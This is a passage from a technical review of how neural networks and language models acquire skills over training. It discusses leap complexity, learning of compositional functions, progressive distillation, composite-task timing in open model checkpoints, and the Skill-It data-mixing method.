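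The two mechanisms lead to different predictions, and simulations confirmed them. When all the patterns in the data were equally strong, the linear network learned them all at once, but the attention model still learned in stages. Adding heads to the attention model shortened its plateaus, while adding neurons to the linear network made little difference. Larger initial weights generally shortened the plateaus. The analysis of how training moves between saddles covers only two-layer networks, although some deeper ones showed similar stages in simulations.

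In the linear case, this theory is an alternative to the prerequisite account. A pattern's early growth depends on its own strength and not on whether the network has learned any other pattern, so removing a strong pattern from the data should not delay a weak one. But this also means that complexity doesn't determine which pattern the network learns first. A pattern's strength $s_k$ is an average over the training examples, so it is larger if the pattern is common, and the order of learning is close to what the frequency account predicts. The theory explains why a network's overall function gets more complex over time, but it doesn't explain as well why a model learns to form plurals before it learns to translate.

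### Staircases and leaps

There is another precise measure of complexity that does depend on intermediate steps. As in the parity tasks, let each bit be $+1$ or $-1$, and suppose a network receives strings of $d$ bits and has to predict a number that depends on three of them. Compare these two functions:

$$h_{\text{product}} = x_1x_2x_3, \qquad h_{\text{staircase}} = x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3.$$

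If the three bits are $+1$, $+1$ and $-1$, the product is $-1$ and the staircase is $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. For both functions, the network receives only the string and the final number. The training data doesn't indicate which bits matter or what the separate terms are.

The second function is named for how each term adds one new bit to those in the previous term. *The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) studies a broader class of such functions. It shows that belonging to this class is necessary and nearly sufficient for a two-layer network to learn a function of a few bits in a number of steps proportional to $d$.

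Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extended this idea to functions whose terms add several bits at once. Any function of bits can be written as a weighted sum of products. Put the products in some order and count how many new bits each one brings in. The largest of these counts is the biggest leap in that order, and the leap complexity of the function is the smallest value one can get by choosing the order well. If $S_1, \dots, S_m$ are the sets of bits in the $m$ products and $\pi$ is an order, then

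$$\text{Leap}(h) = \min_{\pi}\ \max_{i}\ \left|\,S_{\pi(i)} \setminus \left(S_{\pi(1)} \cup \dots \cup S_{\pi(i-1)}\right)\right|.$$

The staircase has a leap of 1, because $x_1$, $x_1x_2$ and $x_1x_2x_3$ each bring in one new bit. The product on its own brings in three bits at once and has a leap of 3. On the theory of Abbe and colleagues, the number of training steps grows as

$$d^{\max(\text{Leap}-1,\,1)},$$

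apart from logarithmic factors. That is $d^2$ for the product and $d$ for the staircase. With strings of 100 bits, the difference is between about 10,000 and about 100, each multiplied by some constant. Every step uses one new example, so the same figures apply to the amount of data.

The reason is the gradient at the start of training. For a product of $k$ bits, the gradient favours the relevant bits by an amount of order $d^{-(k-1)/2}$, which for three bits is $1/d$. Single examples are noisy, so detecting a signal of that size reliably takes roughly $d^2$ of them. The staircase also contains the term $x_1$, whose signal doesn't shrink as the strings get longer, so the network finds this bit quickly. The term $x_1x_2$ equals $x_2$ when $x_1$ is $+1$ and $-x_2$ when $x_1$ is $-1$, so a network that keeps track of $x_1$ can then find $x_2$ about as easily as it found $x_1$. It finds the third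 bit in the same way.

Methods that cannot build new features during training do not have this advantage. Kernel methods, for instance, combine features chosen beforehand. They need at least on the order of $d^D$ examples, where $D$ is the number of bits in the largest term, regardless of the other terms.

| | $x_1x_2x_3$ | $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Bits in the largest term | 3 | 3 |
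| Leap complexity | 3 | 1 |
| Examples for a kernel method | at least about $d^3$ | at least about $d^3$ |
| Training steps for a neural network | about $d^2$ | about $d$ |

Both functions contain the same hardest term, $x_1x_2x_3$, and every training example involves it in both cases. So neither its frequency nor its complexity can explain why the network learns it much sooner as part of the staircase. The only difference is that the staircase includes the intermediate terms, which, under the prerequisite account, help the network learn the hardest one.

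Intermediate terms can help even when they don't form a complete staircase. For a product of six bits, the predicted number of training steps is about $d^5$. If the function also includes the product of three of those bits, this falls to about $d^2$.

The earlier terms don't have to be steps in the calculation. The function $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_1x_2x_3$ also has a leap of 1, although it doesn't contain the intermediate product $x_1x_2$. Leap complexity depends only on which bits the earlier terms reveal, not on whether their values help compute the later ones. It therefore describes a learning dependence that doesn't require execution dependence. The shallow networks may also have learned the 16-bit parity task from its components this way.

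The general formula is still a conjecture. Abbe and colleagues proved a version of it for certain functions of normally distributed inputs, using two-layer networks and a modified training procedure. They also trained an ordinary two-layer network to learn a function of 100-bit strings. The function's terms had 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits, and each term included all the bits of the one before. The network learned the terms in that order, with a plateau before each new group of bits.

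### Compositions that need several layers

A two-layer network can compute a parity, so these examples don't tell us much about tasks in which one part of a network has to use the output of another. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies such a task. As an illustration, the paper describes a text that says John plays quarterback and the football game is on Sunday, followed by the question of what day John plays. To answer, a model has to take two facts from the text and supply a third from memory, that a quarterback plays football.

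In their formal version there are $N$ items and two kinds of lookup table, each of which pairs every item with exactly one item. The input includes $k$ tables, $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_k$, which change from example to example. Another $k$ tables, $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_k$, stay the same and never appear in the input, so the network has to learn them. The answer comes from applying the hidden and visible tables in turn to a starting item $x$:

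$$f(x) = \sigma_k(\pi_k(\cdots\sigma_1(\pi_1(x))\cdots)).$$

This is called a $k$-fold composition. A transformer can compute it with only $\log_2 k + 1$ layers. The first layer computes each single round, and each later layer joins two results from the layer before it, which doubles the number of rounds each result covers, so five layers are enough for a 16-fold composition.

Learning these layers from 16-fold examples alone is much harder. As with parity, a partly correct solution does no better than chance. Wang, Nichani and colleagues prove that any method that learns from averages over examples, as gradient descent essentially does, needs either examples or computation exponential in $k$. Doubling $k$ roughly squares such an exponential requirement. In principle, though, about $kN\log N$ examples would contain enough information.

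The difficulty disappears if the network also trains on shorter compositions. In one version of the training, it trains on 1-fold compositions first, then 2-fold, 4-fold and so on. It then needs at most on the order of $k^4N^6$ examples, again ignoring logarithmic factors. This number is large, but doubling $k$ multiplies it by only 16.

A second theorem gives the same guarantee when the network trains on all these lengths at once. The examples don't need to be put in order, because the network learns its layers in order anyway. An untrained attention layer spreads its attention evenly over all positions, so its output contains no useful signal. The next layer's gradient is essentially zero as a result, so that layer can't begin to learn until the one before it has learned. The late skill here depends on the earlier one in both senses, since the network computes longer compositions from shorter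 ones and has to learn the shorter ones first.

In their proofs, Wang, Nichani and colleagues fix part of each attention layer in advance to suit the solution and give each length of composition its own output layer. They also trained a more standard transformer without these aids, using the Adam optimizer. It learned 4-fold compositions from 100,000 examples divided evenly among 1-fold, 2-fold and 4-fold compositions, but a transformer trained only on 4-fold examples did not. As in the parity experiment, examples of the hard task were more useful when they made up a smaller share of the data.

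### Learning from an unfinished teacher

The shorter compositions are extra training examples, and someone has to know which ones to include. In distillation, a small network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). These outputs can provide intermediate steps that nobody designed. *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared students that learned only from the finished teacher with students that first learned from checkpoints saved during the teacher's training. The students that started with checkpoints learned faster, even though the checkpoints were less accurate than the finished teacher.

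In one task, Panigrahi and colleagues trained a teacher model to find the parity of 6 bits out of 100. Its accuracy stayed near chance for most of the first 10 million steps and then rose quickly. They took a checkpoint each from the beginning, middle and end of this rise. Each student model learned from one of these checkpoints for a million steps and then from the finished teacher. Only the student that started with the middle checkpoint reached 100% accuracy.

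During the rise, the teacher's answers were correlated with the individual bits that mattered. For example, it might answer "odd" slightly more often when one of the six bits was $-1$. A student can easily detect this and so learn which bits to use. The correct parity is not correlated with any single bit, so these correlations faded as the teacher improved. The answers used in the experiment included almost no information about the teacher's confidence, so the useful information was in the pattern of its mistakes.

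The unfinished teacher adds six single-bit terms to the product that the student has to learn, which reduces the leap complexity from 6 to 1. Panigrahi and colleagues prove a related result for simplified training. For 6 chosen bits and a fixed target accuracy, the number of examples the student needs grows as $d^2$ with the help of the intermediate checkpoint, but at least as $d^5$ if the student learns only from correct answers, which are all that a perfect teacher could provide.

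They then looked for the same effect in language, using BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words. They first trained it on sentences from an artificial grammar and measured how much its prediction for a missing word changed when they also hid the words nearby. This dependence on nearby words rose, peaked while the loss was falling quickly, and then declined as the model made more use of distant words. The checkpoint from the peak was the most useful for teaching a student. A teacher trained on Wikipedia and books went through similar phases, and its student also became more accurate when learning from intermediate checkpoints.

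These phases resemble the ones that Michaelov and colleagues found, and the results suggest that learning from short stretches of text may help a model use longer ones. But the evidence for ordinary text is fairly weak, because a checkpoint from the middle of training differs from the finished model in many ways besides its reliance on nearby words, and the checkpoint's predictions may simply be easier for a small student to imitate. The parity result is more convincing because we know exactly what the student was missing.

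### Which complexity accounts are rivals

Strength and dependence can both delay learning within a single task. Wortsman Zurich, Tabanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery*, analyze a function with two levels. The lower level consists of many features, each calculated from $d$ input numbers by a polynomial of degree $q$. The upper level combines the squares of these features into one number, giving the $i$th feature a weight $a_i$ that shrinks in proportion to $i^{-\gamma}$. The number of examples needed to detect the $i$th feature is about

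$$n_i \approx \frac{d^q}{a_i^2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.4$, the value Wortsman Zurich and colleagues used in their experiments, the tenth feature needs about six times as much data as the first. It does not depend on the first feature, and needs more data only because it has less influence on the answer. The upper level does depend on the lower one, because the method estimates the upper level from the features it has already recovered. Working level by level takes on the order of $d^q$ examples for the strongest features, while a kernel method that ignores the levels needs more than $d^{2q}$. But they designed their method for this structure and did not train a network by gradient descent, so they chose the order of the two levels rather than discovering it.

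A complexity account competes with the prerequisite account only if a function's complexity doesn't depend on what else the network learns. This is true of the length of a word sequence, the number of units a function requires, and the number of bits in its largest term. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope, et al., 2024) describes two more such approaches. One measures how often a network with random parameters computes a given function, counting only the networks that fit the training data. The other treats extremely wide networks as kernel methods, so their initial features determine which functions they learn easily. None of these measures explains why a network should learn $x_1x_2x_3$ sooner when the target also includes $x_1$ and $x_1x_2$.

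Leap complexity explains why some functions are learned late, but only because it counts the new bits that each term adds to the earlier ones. An account that uses it is therefore a version of the prerequisite account. It is a useful version because researchers can calculate the leap from the target function before training and predict how much an intermediate step should help.

However, nobody can write translation or multi-step arithmetic as a sum of terms, so researchers who study these skills have to decide which simpler tasks are likely components and then look for them in the model's checkpoints.

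## Composite tasks in the checkpoints of open language models

Liu and colleagues built 38 of their 91 tasks by combining simpler ones, so they knew in advance which components each composite had. The other 53 are simple tasks, such as copying a string, translating a word, naming a country's capital, or adding two small numbers. Each composite applies one simple task to the result of another. For example, one puts a verb in its -ing form and then in capitals, so "run" becomes "running" and then "RUNNING". Some composites have a third step, which reverses the spelling to give "GNINNUR".

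In tasks like these, the prompt contains a few worked examples followed by a new word, and the model has to infer what to do with the word. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the expected one exactly.

| Task | Type | Input | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| -ing form | simple | run | running |
| Capitals | simple | b | B |
| -ing form, then capitals | composite | run | RUNNING |
| English to Spanish | simple | hello | hola |
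| First letter | simple | the cat went up the tree | t |
| English to Spanish, then first letter | composite | hello | h |

Liu and colleagues ran these tests on checkpoints of models from the Pythia, OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and LLM360 families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They wanted to know whether different models learn the tasks in the same order, and whether they learn composite tasks after their component tasks.

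### The same order in different models

Liu and colleagues dated each task by the first checkpoint at which a model's accuracy exceeded 80%. They compared the order of tasks between models using rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation between two models averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64, between the smallest Pythia model and the largest OLMo-2 model, to 0.93. LLM360's two models, Amber and Crystal, correlated at 0.87, although Amber's training text leans toward ordinary language and Crystal's toward computer code.

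It isn't entirely clear which models and tasks the average covers. Liu and colleagues list nine models and use nine in their appendix, but their main table of correlations has ten. They describe 91 tasks, but the comparisons in the appendix use between 93 and 107. These discrepancies probably matter little, because the averages in the appendix are similar, at 0.86 with a threshold of 50% and 0.79 when a model had to stay above 80% for three checkpoints in a row.

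The treatment of unlearned tasks matters more. Liu and colleagues put every task that a model never learned in a shared last place, which can make two orders look more alike than they are. Suppose two models both fail to learn the same 30 out of 100 tasks, and the orders in which they learn the other 70 are unrelated. Their rank correlation would still be about 0.65. Liu and colleagues don't report how many tasks each model failed to learn, so we can't tell how much of the 0.81 comes from this. If two models fail on the same tasks, that is a real regularity, but it is evidence about which tasks are hard for them, not about the order in which they learned the rest.

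Agreement was much weaker with relative thresholds. The average correlation was 0.53 when a task counted as learned once the model reached half of its own best score, and 0.50 when the model had to reach four fifths. At the four-fifths threshold, the correlation between one of the Pythia models and the largest OLMo-2 model was only 0.08. Weak models with poor best scores may explain part of this drop. Having fewer tasks tied for last place may explain some of the rest, because a relative threshold gives a date to every task on which the model ever scores above zero.

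The order of the training text doesn't seem to explain the order of learning. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained small Pythia models on 300 billion tokens in several orders. One followed the age at which people learn words, another how common the words are, and a third the variety of verbs. All the models went through the same sequence of phases as models trained on randomly ordered text. These phases describe a model's general state rather than particular skills, so the result is only indirect evidence about when a model learns to translate or add.

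In *From Next-Token to Mathematics*, Mishra, Poesia and Goodman (2025) wrote new problems for 44 mathematical skills, from kindergarten to eighth grade, in the Common Core, an American school curriculum. They found that open language models learned these skills in an order that correlates with the curriculum's, even though the training text was in random order.

A model could learn skills in the order of a school curriculum for any of three reasons, because a curriculum mixes dependence, complexity and frequency. Schools teach addition before multiplication partly because multiplication builds on it, but curriculum designers also tend to put easy topics before hard ones and everyday topics before specialized ones. Small sums appear in shopping lists, recipes and news reports, while systems of equations appear mostly in textbooks. The composite tasks are a better test of the prerequisite account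 because their components are known.

### Whether composites come after their components

In 54 of the 76 cases Liu and colleagues report, the composite passed the threshold no earlier than either of its components. It passed before one component in 19 cases and before both in 3.

The paper doesn't explain what the 76 cases are. Testing 38 composites in nine models would give 342 cases, and checking each component separately would give at least twice as many. Since 76 is twice 38, each composite may count twice, but it's unclear why.

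The order is not random. If a composite task and its two components were learned in random order with no ties, the composite would come last in a third of the 76 cases, or about 25, and first in another 25. It came last in 54 cases and first in 3.

Ties make the 54 weaker evidence, because a composite that passes at the same checkpoint as its components counts as being in order. Liu and colleagues say that their checkpoints are roughly 20 billion tokens apart, but 20 checkpoints spread over a trillion tokens would be about 50 billion apart. With gaps this large, a model may have learned some of the tied composites before their components.

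A composite that a model never learns also counts as learned no earlier than its components. Twelve of the 38 composites end by reversing the spelling of a word, and Liu and colleagues mention that scores on such tasks were usually zero throughout training, probably because models process text in tokens rather than letters. If these twelve composites account for a proportional 24 of the 76 cases, then 24 of the 54 cases in order involve a composite that the models hardly ever got right. Without them, 30 of the remaining 52 cases would be in order, which is still well above a third but far from a firm rule.

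All three cases where the composite came before both components involve the first-letter task. As the table shows, the model must give the first letter of a whole sentence in the simple version, but only the first letter of a single word in the composite. A model might be able to do the second before the first. It might also get some composite answers right without translating, since "hello" and "hola" begin with the same letter. So these cases show only that a model can pass the composite test before the tests Liu and colleagues chose for the components, not that it can learn a composite before its real components.

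The same problem affects some cases where models learn the component before the composite. The capitals test uses single letters, but a model that can change "b" to "B" may not yet be able to change "running" to "RUNNING". The composite may come later because it depends on a harder version of the component that nobody tested.

### Why composites would be late anyway

Even with perfect tests and more frequent checkpoints, composites would tend to pass a threshold later than their components. Suppose a model gets a composite right exactly when it gets both components right, and that its errors on the two components are independent. Then the accuracy on the composite is the product of the other two accuracies,

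$$p_{\text{composite}} = p_A \times p_B.$$

When both components reach 80%, the composite is only at 64%. To reach 80% on the composite, a model that is equally good at both components needs

$$p_A = p_B = \sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.894.$$

With three components, each would have to reach about 92.8%.

The resulting delay depends on how quickly the components improve. If accuracy on each component follows an S-shaped curve and takes 100 billion tokens to rise from 10% to 90%, it reaches 89.4% about 17 billion tokens after it reaches 80%. The composite would therefore pass the threshold that much later than its components. This delay is shorter than the likely gap between checkpoints, so it would often appear as a tie and count as being in order.

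The delay almost disappears if the model learned one component much earlier than the other. At 99% accuracy on capitals, for example, the model needs only 80.8% on -ing forms to reach 80% on the composite, so the composite reaches 80% just after the later component does.

This delay doesn't involve learning dependence, since the formula would hold even if practice on the components had no effect on how the model learns to combine them. The order doesn't require independent errors. If a model can get a composite right only on words where it gets both components right, its accuracy on the composite can't be higher than its accuracy on either component, so the composite can't pass the threshold first. Execution dependence is enough to guarantee this order, just as a pupil who starts directly on two-digit sums can't be better at them than at the one-digit sums they contain.

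Frequency and complexity could also explain this order, as with Spanish question generation. Liu and colleagues didn't measure how often each task appears in the training text, and "RUNNING" is surely much rarer than "running". Every composite task also requires an extra step.

A comparison with the product rule would be more informative than the order alone. At each checkpoint, researchers could multiply a model's accuracies on the components and compare the product with its accuracy on the composite. If the two matched, the model would need nothing beyond the components, whereas a lower composite accuracy would mean it still had something to learn about combining them. To find out whether learning a component earlier also makes the model learn the composite earlier, researchers would need either to intervene in training or to compare many training runs in which the component happened to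 appear at different times.

### Combinations of skills in larger models

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) make a related argument about how models get better at combining skills as they get larger and train on more text. They assume that understanding a text requires a fixed number of skills, $k$, drawn at random from a very long list, and they measure understanding with multiple-choice questions about the text. They also assume that a model's error rate on these questions closely follows its excess loss, the part of the loss that a perfect predictor could avoid. According to a well-known scaling law, using ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data cuts the excess loss by about half.

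Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10% of texts. Those could include every text that needs one particular skill, but they can't include most of the texts for a large number of skills, because each text combines skills at random. Arora and Goyal use this to prove guarantees of the form "for at least 80% of skills, the model makes mistakes on no more than 16% of the texts that need the skill", where the percentages depend on $k$ and the error rate.

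Now suppose that scaling the model up tenfold reduces its mistakes to 5% of texts. If we join the texts at random into pairs, at most 10% of the joined texts contain a mistake, the same share as for single texts before. Each joined text needs $2k$ skills, which we can treat as $k$ random pairs of skills. The original argument then gives the same guarantee for pairs of skills as it did for single skills. After another tenfold increase, the guarantee extends to combinations of four skills.

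This improvement is surprisingly fast. With 10,000 skills there are about 50 million pairs and more than 400 trillion combinations of four, so no training text could contain examples of them all. If Arora and Goyal are right, a model must become competent at many combinations it has never seen. This is a problem for a simple frequency account, in which a model learns each combination only from examples of it.

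But the theory gives little support to the prerequisite account. It uses much the same arithmetic as the product rule, since two skills that each fail 5% of the time can cause failures in at most 10% of the cases that need both. It does not require a model to learn the single skills first, or imply that learning them makes a combination easier to learn.

The guarantee is also a lower bound on how good models are at combinations of skills. It limits how far combinations can lag behind single skills, but it doesn't show that they lag. It compares models trained at different scales, not checkpoints from the same run. Arora and Goyal add that more common skills should reach a given level sooner than rare ones, so frequency is also part of their theory.

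### Predicting the learning curve of a composite

Liu and colleagues also tried to predict a model's accuracy on a composite task throughout training without testing that task at each checkpoint. They represented each task by a long list of numbers, the model's average internal activity at the end of prompts it had answered correctly. They then predicted the composite's learning curve from those of tasks with similar lists.

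Predictions of accuracy on a composite task were off by 7 to 20 percentage points on average, depending on the model, when they were based on all the other tasks, including other composites. Predictions based only on simple tasks were worse for every model, by an average of 13.5 points. Liu and colleagues call this a "composition bottleneck".

Despite the name, the result measures errors in the predictions, and it doesn't show that models had learned the components but couldn't combine them. Predictions based only on simple tasks indicated fairly well when a composite would improve, but not how accurate the model would be. Across the models, the squared correlation between predicted and actual curves averaged 0.69 for these predictions, compared with 0.75 when the predictions used all the tasks.

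The product rule would lead to errors of this kind, since two components at 80% give a composite at only 64%. Other composites unsurprisingly help with the prediction, because two that end in capitals are likely to have similar learning curves. Finding out whether a model can do both steps but not the composite requires testing all three on the same examples.

### When both steps work and the composite fails

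Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) ran such a test in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*. In one of their 18 tasks, the model is given a film's title and has to produce the year its director was born. For *Cape Fear*, the first step is to identify the director, Martin Scorsese, and the second is to give his birth year, 1942. They tested the two steps separately, then the composite. Among the examples where the model got both steps right, they measured the share where it got the composite wrong, which is known as the compositionality gap.

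If the product rule were exact, this gap would be zero. On four selected tasks, it was 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) and 39% for the largest (405 billion). For OLMo-2, one of the families that Liu and colleagues studied, the gap fell from 74% at 1 billion parameters to 49% at 32 billion. The improvement slowed as the models grew, and the largest Llama 3 model did no better than the 70-billion-parameter one.

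With a gap of 39%, a model that always got both steps right would still get only 61% of composites right, too few to pass a threshold of 80%. Across the 18 tasks, a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters showed no correlation between how often it got both steps right and how often it then got the composite right. So the components alone often don't determine when a composite will pass a threshold.

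Some of these failures may occur mainly because the model misunderstands the question, not because it can't combine the facts it knows. The prompts contain ten examples of inputs and answers but don't name the steps, so the model has to recognize that the number after a film title is the birth year of its director. A model could know both facts and still miss this. Khandelwal and Pavlick chose this format to avoid pushing the model toward solving the task in two steps.

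Writing out intermediate steps seems to help. Khandelwal and Pavlick compared two reasoning models, which generate a long piece of working before they answer, with ordinary models of the same generation. The gap was 31% instead of 41% for DeepSeek's models and 18% instead of 49% for OpenAI's. (These are all models from 2024 and 2025. OpenAI doesn't publish how it trained its models, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the written steps.)

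*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) separates the two possible problems, because the model doesn't have to work out which steps to carry out. In its experiments, researchers taught skills to language models without changing the models' own parameters. Each skill was a block of 20 learned vectors placed before the input, where the model processes them like tokens. One block makes the model move the first digit of a number to the end, so that 26647378 becomes 66473782. Another makes it swap neighbouring digits, which would turn this result into 66747328.

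The researchers trained each block separately, then placed two blocks before the same number and asked the model for the final answer. Average accuracy ranged from 0.9% to 6.4% across models. When the model wrote down the result of the first skill before using the second in a separate step, accuracy rose to between 88.2% and 100%. For all 27 pairs of skills, single-step accuracy was significantly below the product of the accuracies on the two skills. Similar experiments with skills for editing short records gave single-step averages of at most 7.6%, even though the researchers included only pairs in which the model had reached at least 90% on each skill alone.

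The skills could combine when they had been trained together. The researchers trained each digit block next to operations that the model already knew, and the median accuracy on these combinations was 100%. They also trained blocks next to other learned blocks, and in two of the models these pairs reached median accuracies of 98.0% and 95.3%. The medians fell to 12.7% and 0.5% when the researchers replaced the partner with a different block for the same operation, even though that block worked at least 90% of the time on its own.

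A model can therefore learn a skill well enough to pass its test, but not in a form that another skill can use. Ordinary training is less likely to produce this mismatch, because the model learns all its skills together and stores them in the same parameters. But the experiment shows why the time when a model learns a component skill may be a poor guide to when it can learn the composite. The model might pass the component's test at one checkpoint, while other skills can use the component only much later.

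### Examples of the components in a prompt

Language models can also learn new tasks from examples in a prompt, with no change to their parameters. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether examples of two simple tasks would help a model do a composite task that combines them. In one case, an asterisk before two words means the model should replace each word with its opposite, so "dry lie" becomes "wet stand". A hash sign after two words means it should swap them. When both signs appear, the model should do both, so "eager proud" becomes "humble listless".

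In tests of 12 models on nine composite tasks like this, adding examples of the composite task improved the results, but adding examples of the simple tasks usually made them worse. One Llama model's average accuracy was 7.5 percentage points lower with 30 examples of each simple task than with 2.

The models often carried out only one of the two steps. With more examples of one simple task, their answers to composite questions looked more like answers to that task. They seemed to match the question to whichever examples had similar signs, rather than apply both steps that the two signs together called for. When the signs in the composite questions differed from those in the examples, the number of simple examples made little difference.

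These results don't necessarily contradict the parity experiments, where a network learned a 16-bit composite only if its training included the components, because the two cases involve different kinds of learning. In the parity task, training on the components changed the network's parameters over millions of examples, and the network could then build on what it had learned to solve the composite. In a prompt, the model has only a few examples to work out which task to do, and examples of the simple tasks can lead it to the wrong answer.

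The researchers reversed much of this effect by showing the models where each simple task belonged in the composite task. They rewrote the simple examples as composite examples with a step missing and marked the gap with a special symbol. Accuracy on composite questions then improved. The models could already find opposites and swap words, but they had lacked information about how the two steps fit together.

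This affects how we interpret the checkpoints, because Liu and colleagues also used examples in the prompt to test their composite tasks. A model at an early checkpoint might be able to form "running" and write it in capitals, yet fail to infer from the examples that it should do both. It would then succeed at the composite task late because it hadn't learned to interpret this kind of prompt, even if it already had the underlying skills.

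### Composites solved without the intermediate step

A model that solves a composite task may not have used its components. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the intermediate answer inside a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters. At each layer, one can convert the model's internal state into a ranking of words. If the model solves the task in two steps, the intermediate answer should rise in this ranking before the final one does.

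One task was to give the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word. Given "bogus", for instance, a model working in steps should arrive at "authentic" and then at "auténtico". The English opposite was clearly visible in the middle layers on this task. Another task was to give the birth year of a film's director, and there the director's name didn't appear before the year. The model had answered both steps correctly when asked about them separately, so it knew who the director was, but it seems to have gone directly from the film to the year.

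Most examples (82%) were clearly of one kind or the other, with either a very weak or a strong sign of an intermediate answer. Even tasks with the same structure could differ. The model showed different patterns when adding 10 to a number and doubling the result than when adding 100 and doubling it. The method can miss information that doesn't show up in the ranking of words, but Khandelwal and Pavlick got similar results when they read the model's internal state in another way and when they intervened on it.

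They also found a likely reason for the difference. A language model represents words as long lists of numbers, and for some tasks, adding the same fixed list to the input's numbers gives roughly the answer's numbers. The better this worked for a composite task, the less sign there was of an intermediate step. How well it worked accounted for about 65% of the variation between tasks. Whether the model used an intermediate step was only weakly related to how often it was right, so the direct route was not simply a poor substitute.

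A model may therefore do a composite task without going through the two steps the researchers designed. This could explain why some composites pass the threshold before one of their components. If a model goes directly from "hello" to the first letter of "hola", its accuracy on the composite doesn't depend on whether it can produce the whole Spanish word, so the product rule no longer applies.

A model that solves a task directly may still have needed an earlier skill to learn it. It could first solve the task in two steps and later find a shortcut, as children do when they stop counting on their fingers. Researchers have seen attention heads change their function during training, so the finished network may contain no trace of how it learned. In the film task, removing text about who directed which film from the training data should make the model learn the years later or not at all if it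 first needed the directors' names. It should make little difference to the timing if the model learned the years directly.

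## Skill-It: estimating a skill graph from training runs

Published checkpoints show when a model learned each skill, but not what would have happened if it had trained on different text. To study this, Chen and colleagues trained language models on different mixtures of skills and estimated a skill graph from the results. Their method, Skill-It, uses the graph to decide how much to train a model on each skill.

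### The rule for drawing an arrow

For Chen and colleagues, a model has learned a skill once its loss on held-out examples of that skill reaches a chosen value. Let $N_B(B)$ be the number of examples a model needs to learn skill $B$ when it trains on $B$ alone, and let $N_B(A,B)$ be the total number it needs when it trains on equal parts of $B$ and another skill, $A$. The graph has an arrow from $A$ to $B$ if

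$$N_B(A,B) \le N_B(B).$$

This condition is hard to meet because the examples of $A$ count toward the total. Suppose a model needs 1,000 examples to learn $B$ alone. If $A$ has no effect, the model needs 2,000 examples of the mixture, so there is no arrow. If $A$ helps and the model needs only 1,400, it has learned $B$ from 700 examples of $B$ instead of 1,000, but there is still no arrow. There is an arrow only if $A$ cuts the number of $B$ examples at least in half.

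An arrow usually indicates at most a helping prerequisite. If the model also learns $B$ in the run without $A$, then $A$ isn't a strict prerequisite for $B$.

Chen and colleagues call a collection of skills an ordered skill set if its graph has some but not all of the possible arrows. If a graph has no arrows, the skills are independent, and the best way to learn one is to train on it alone. If the graph has every possible arrow, all the skills help each other, and a random mixture should work as well as any other. Choosing the mixture carefully should only help for graphs between these extremes.

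### Estimating the graph

Chen and colleagues describe two ways to estimate the arrows. The pairwise procedure trains a model on each skill alone for a fixed number of steps, then trains the same starting model on each pair of skills for the same number of steps. Let $\Delta_B$ be the drop in loss on $B$ over a run. The graph gets an arrow from $A$ to $B$ if

$$\Delta_B(A,B) > \Delta_B(B),$$

that is, if half the training on $B$ plus half on $A$ lowers the loss on $B$ by more than training on $B$ throughout. The strength of the arrow can be set in proportion to the difference. With 38 skills, this takes 38 single runs and 703 runs on pairs.

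The linear procedure needs only the 38 single runs, and these can be short. It draws an arrow from $A$ to $B$ if training on $A$ alone lowers the loss on $B$ at all, so that $\Delta_B(A) > 0$. It also works when a developer has a test for $B$ but no training data. But its criterion is much easier to meet than the pairwise one. A hundred training steps on writing English questions might lower the loss on Spanish questions a little, even if a hundred steps on Spanish questions would lower it far more. The linear procedure would then draw an arrow, but the pairwise procedure might not.

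A graph's density is the share of possible arrows that it contains. Chen and colleagues used the linear procedure to find the density of the skill graph for each of three collections of text.

| Collection | What counts as a skill | Density |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (instructions with answers) | type of instruction, such as "list" or "edit" | 97.4% |
| Natural Instructions | task category, such as question generation | 42.7% |
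| Pile of Law (legal and administrative texts) | source of the text, such as tax rulings | 3.9% |

The Alpaca graph may even be complete, meaning that every skill helps every other one. It has 38 skills, so a table of all possible arrows has 1,444 entries, 38 of which would link a skill to itself. Chen and colleagues set those 38 to zero in their diagram. If they also counted them as missing arrows, a complete graph would have a density of 1,406 out of 1,444, or 97.4%.

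Listing and editing seem unlikely to be prerequisites for each other. More plausibly, practice with any kind of instruction teaches a model the general form of an answer. When Chen and colleagues trained on equal parts of all the instruction types instead of a random sample, the average loss improved by only 0.007, as expected if the types are nearly interchangeable. In the Pile of Law, by contrast, 150 steps of training on one source usually did not lower the loss on another. So the graph's density depends a lot on how researchers divide up the data.

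Skill-It also tried to find skills automatically, using logic puzzles with five known skills. Grouping the puzzles by how a model represents them internally put at most 39% in the right group. Grouping them by how the loss on each puzzle changed over ten training runs got 61% right. Puzzles that use the same skill tend to have similar learning curves.

### Choosing the training data

Skill-It divides training into rounds and adjusts the mixture after each one. Let $p_i$ be the share of the data that exercises skill $i$, $L_j$ the current loss on skill $j$, and $A_{ij}$ the strength of the arrow from $i$ to $j$, where $A_{ii}$ is the effect of a skill's own data. Chen and colleagues assume that a round of training changes the loss as follows:

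$$L_j^{\text{new}} = L_j\left(1 - \sum_i A_{ij}\,p_i\right).$$

Each skill thus lowers the loss on $j$ in proportion to its share of the data and the strength of its arrow. From this assumption they derive a rule for the next mixture,

$$p_i^{\text{new}} \propto p_i \exp\left(\eta \sum_j A_{ij} L_j\right),$$

where $\eta$ controls how sharply the mixture changes. A skill gets more data if the model is still bad at it, or at the skills it helps.

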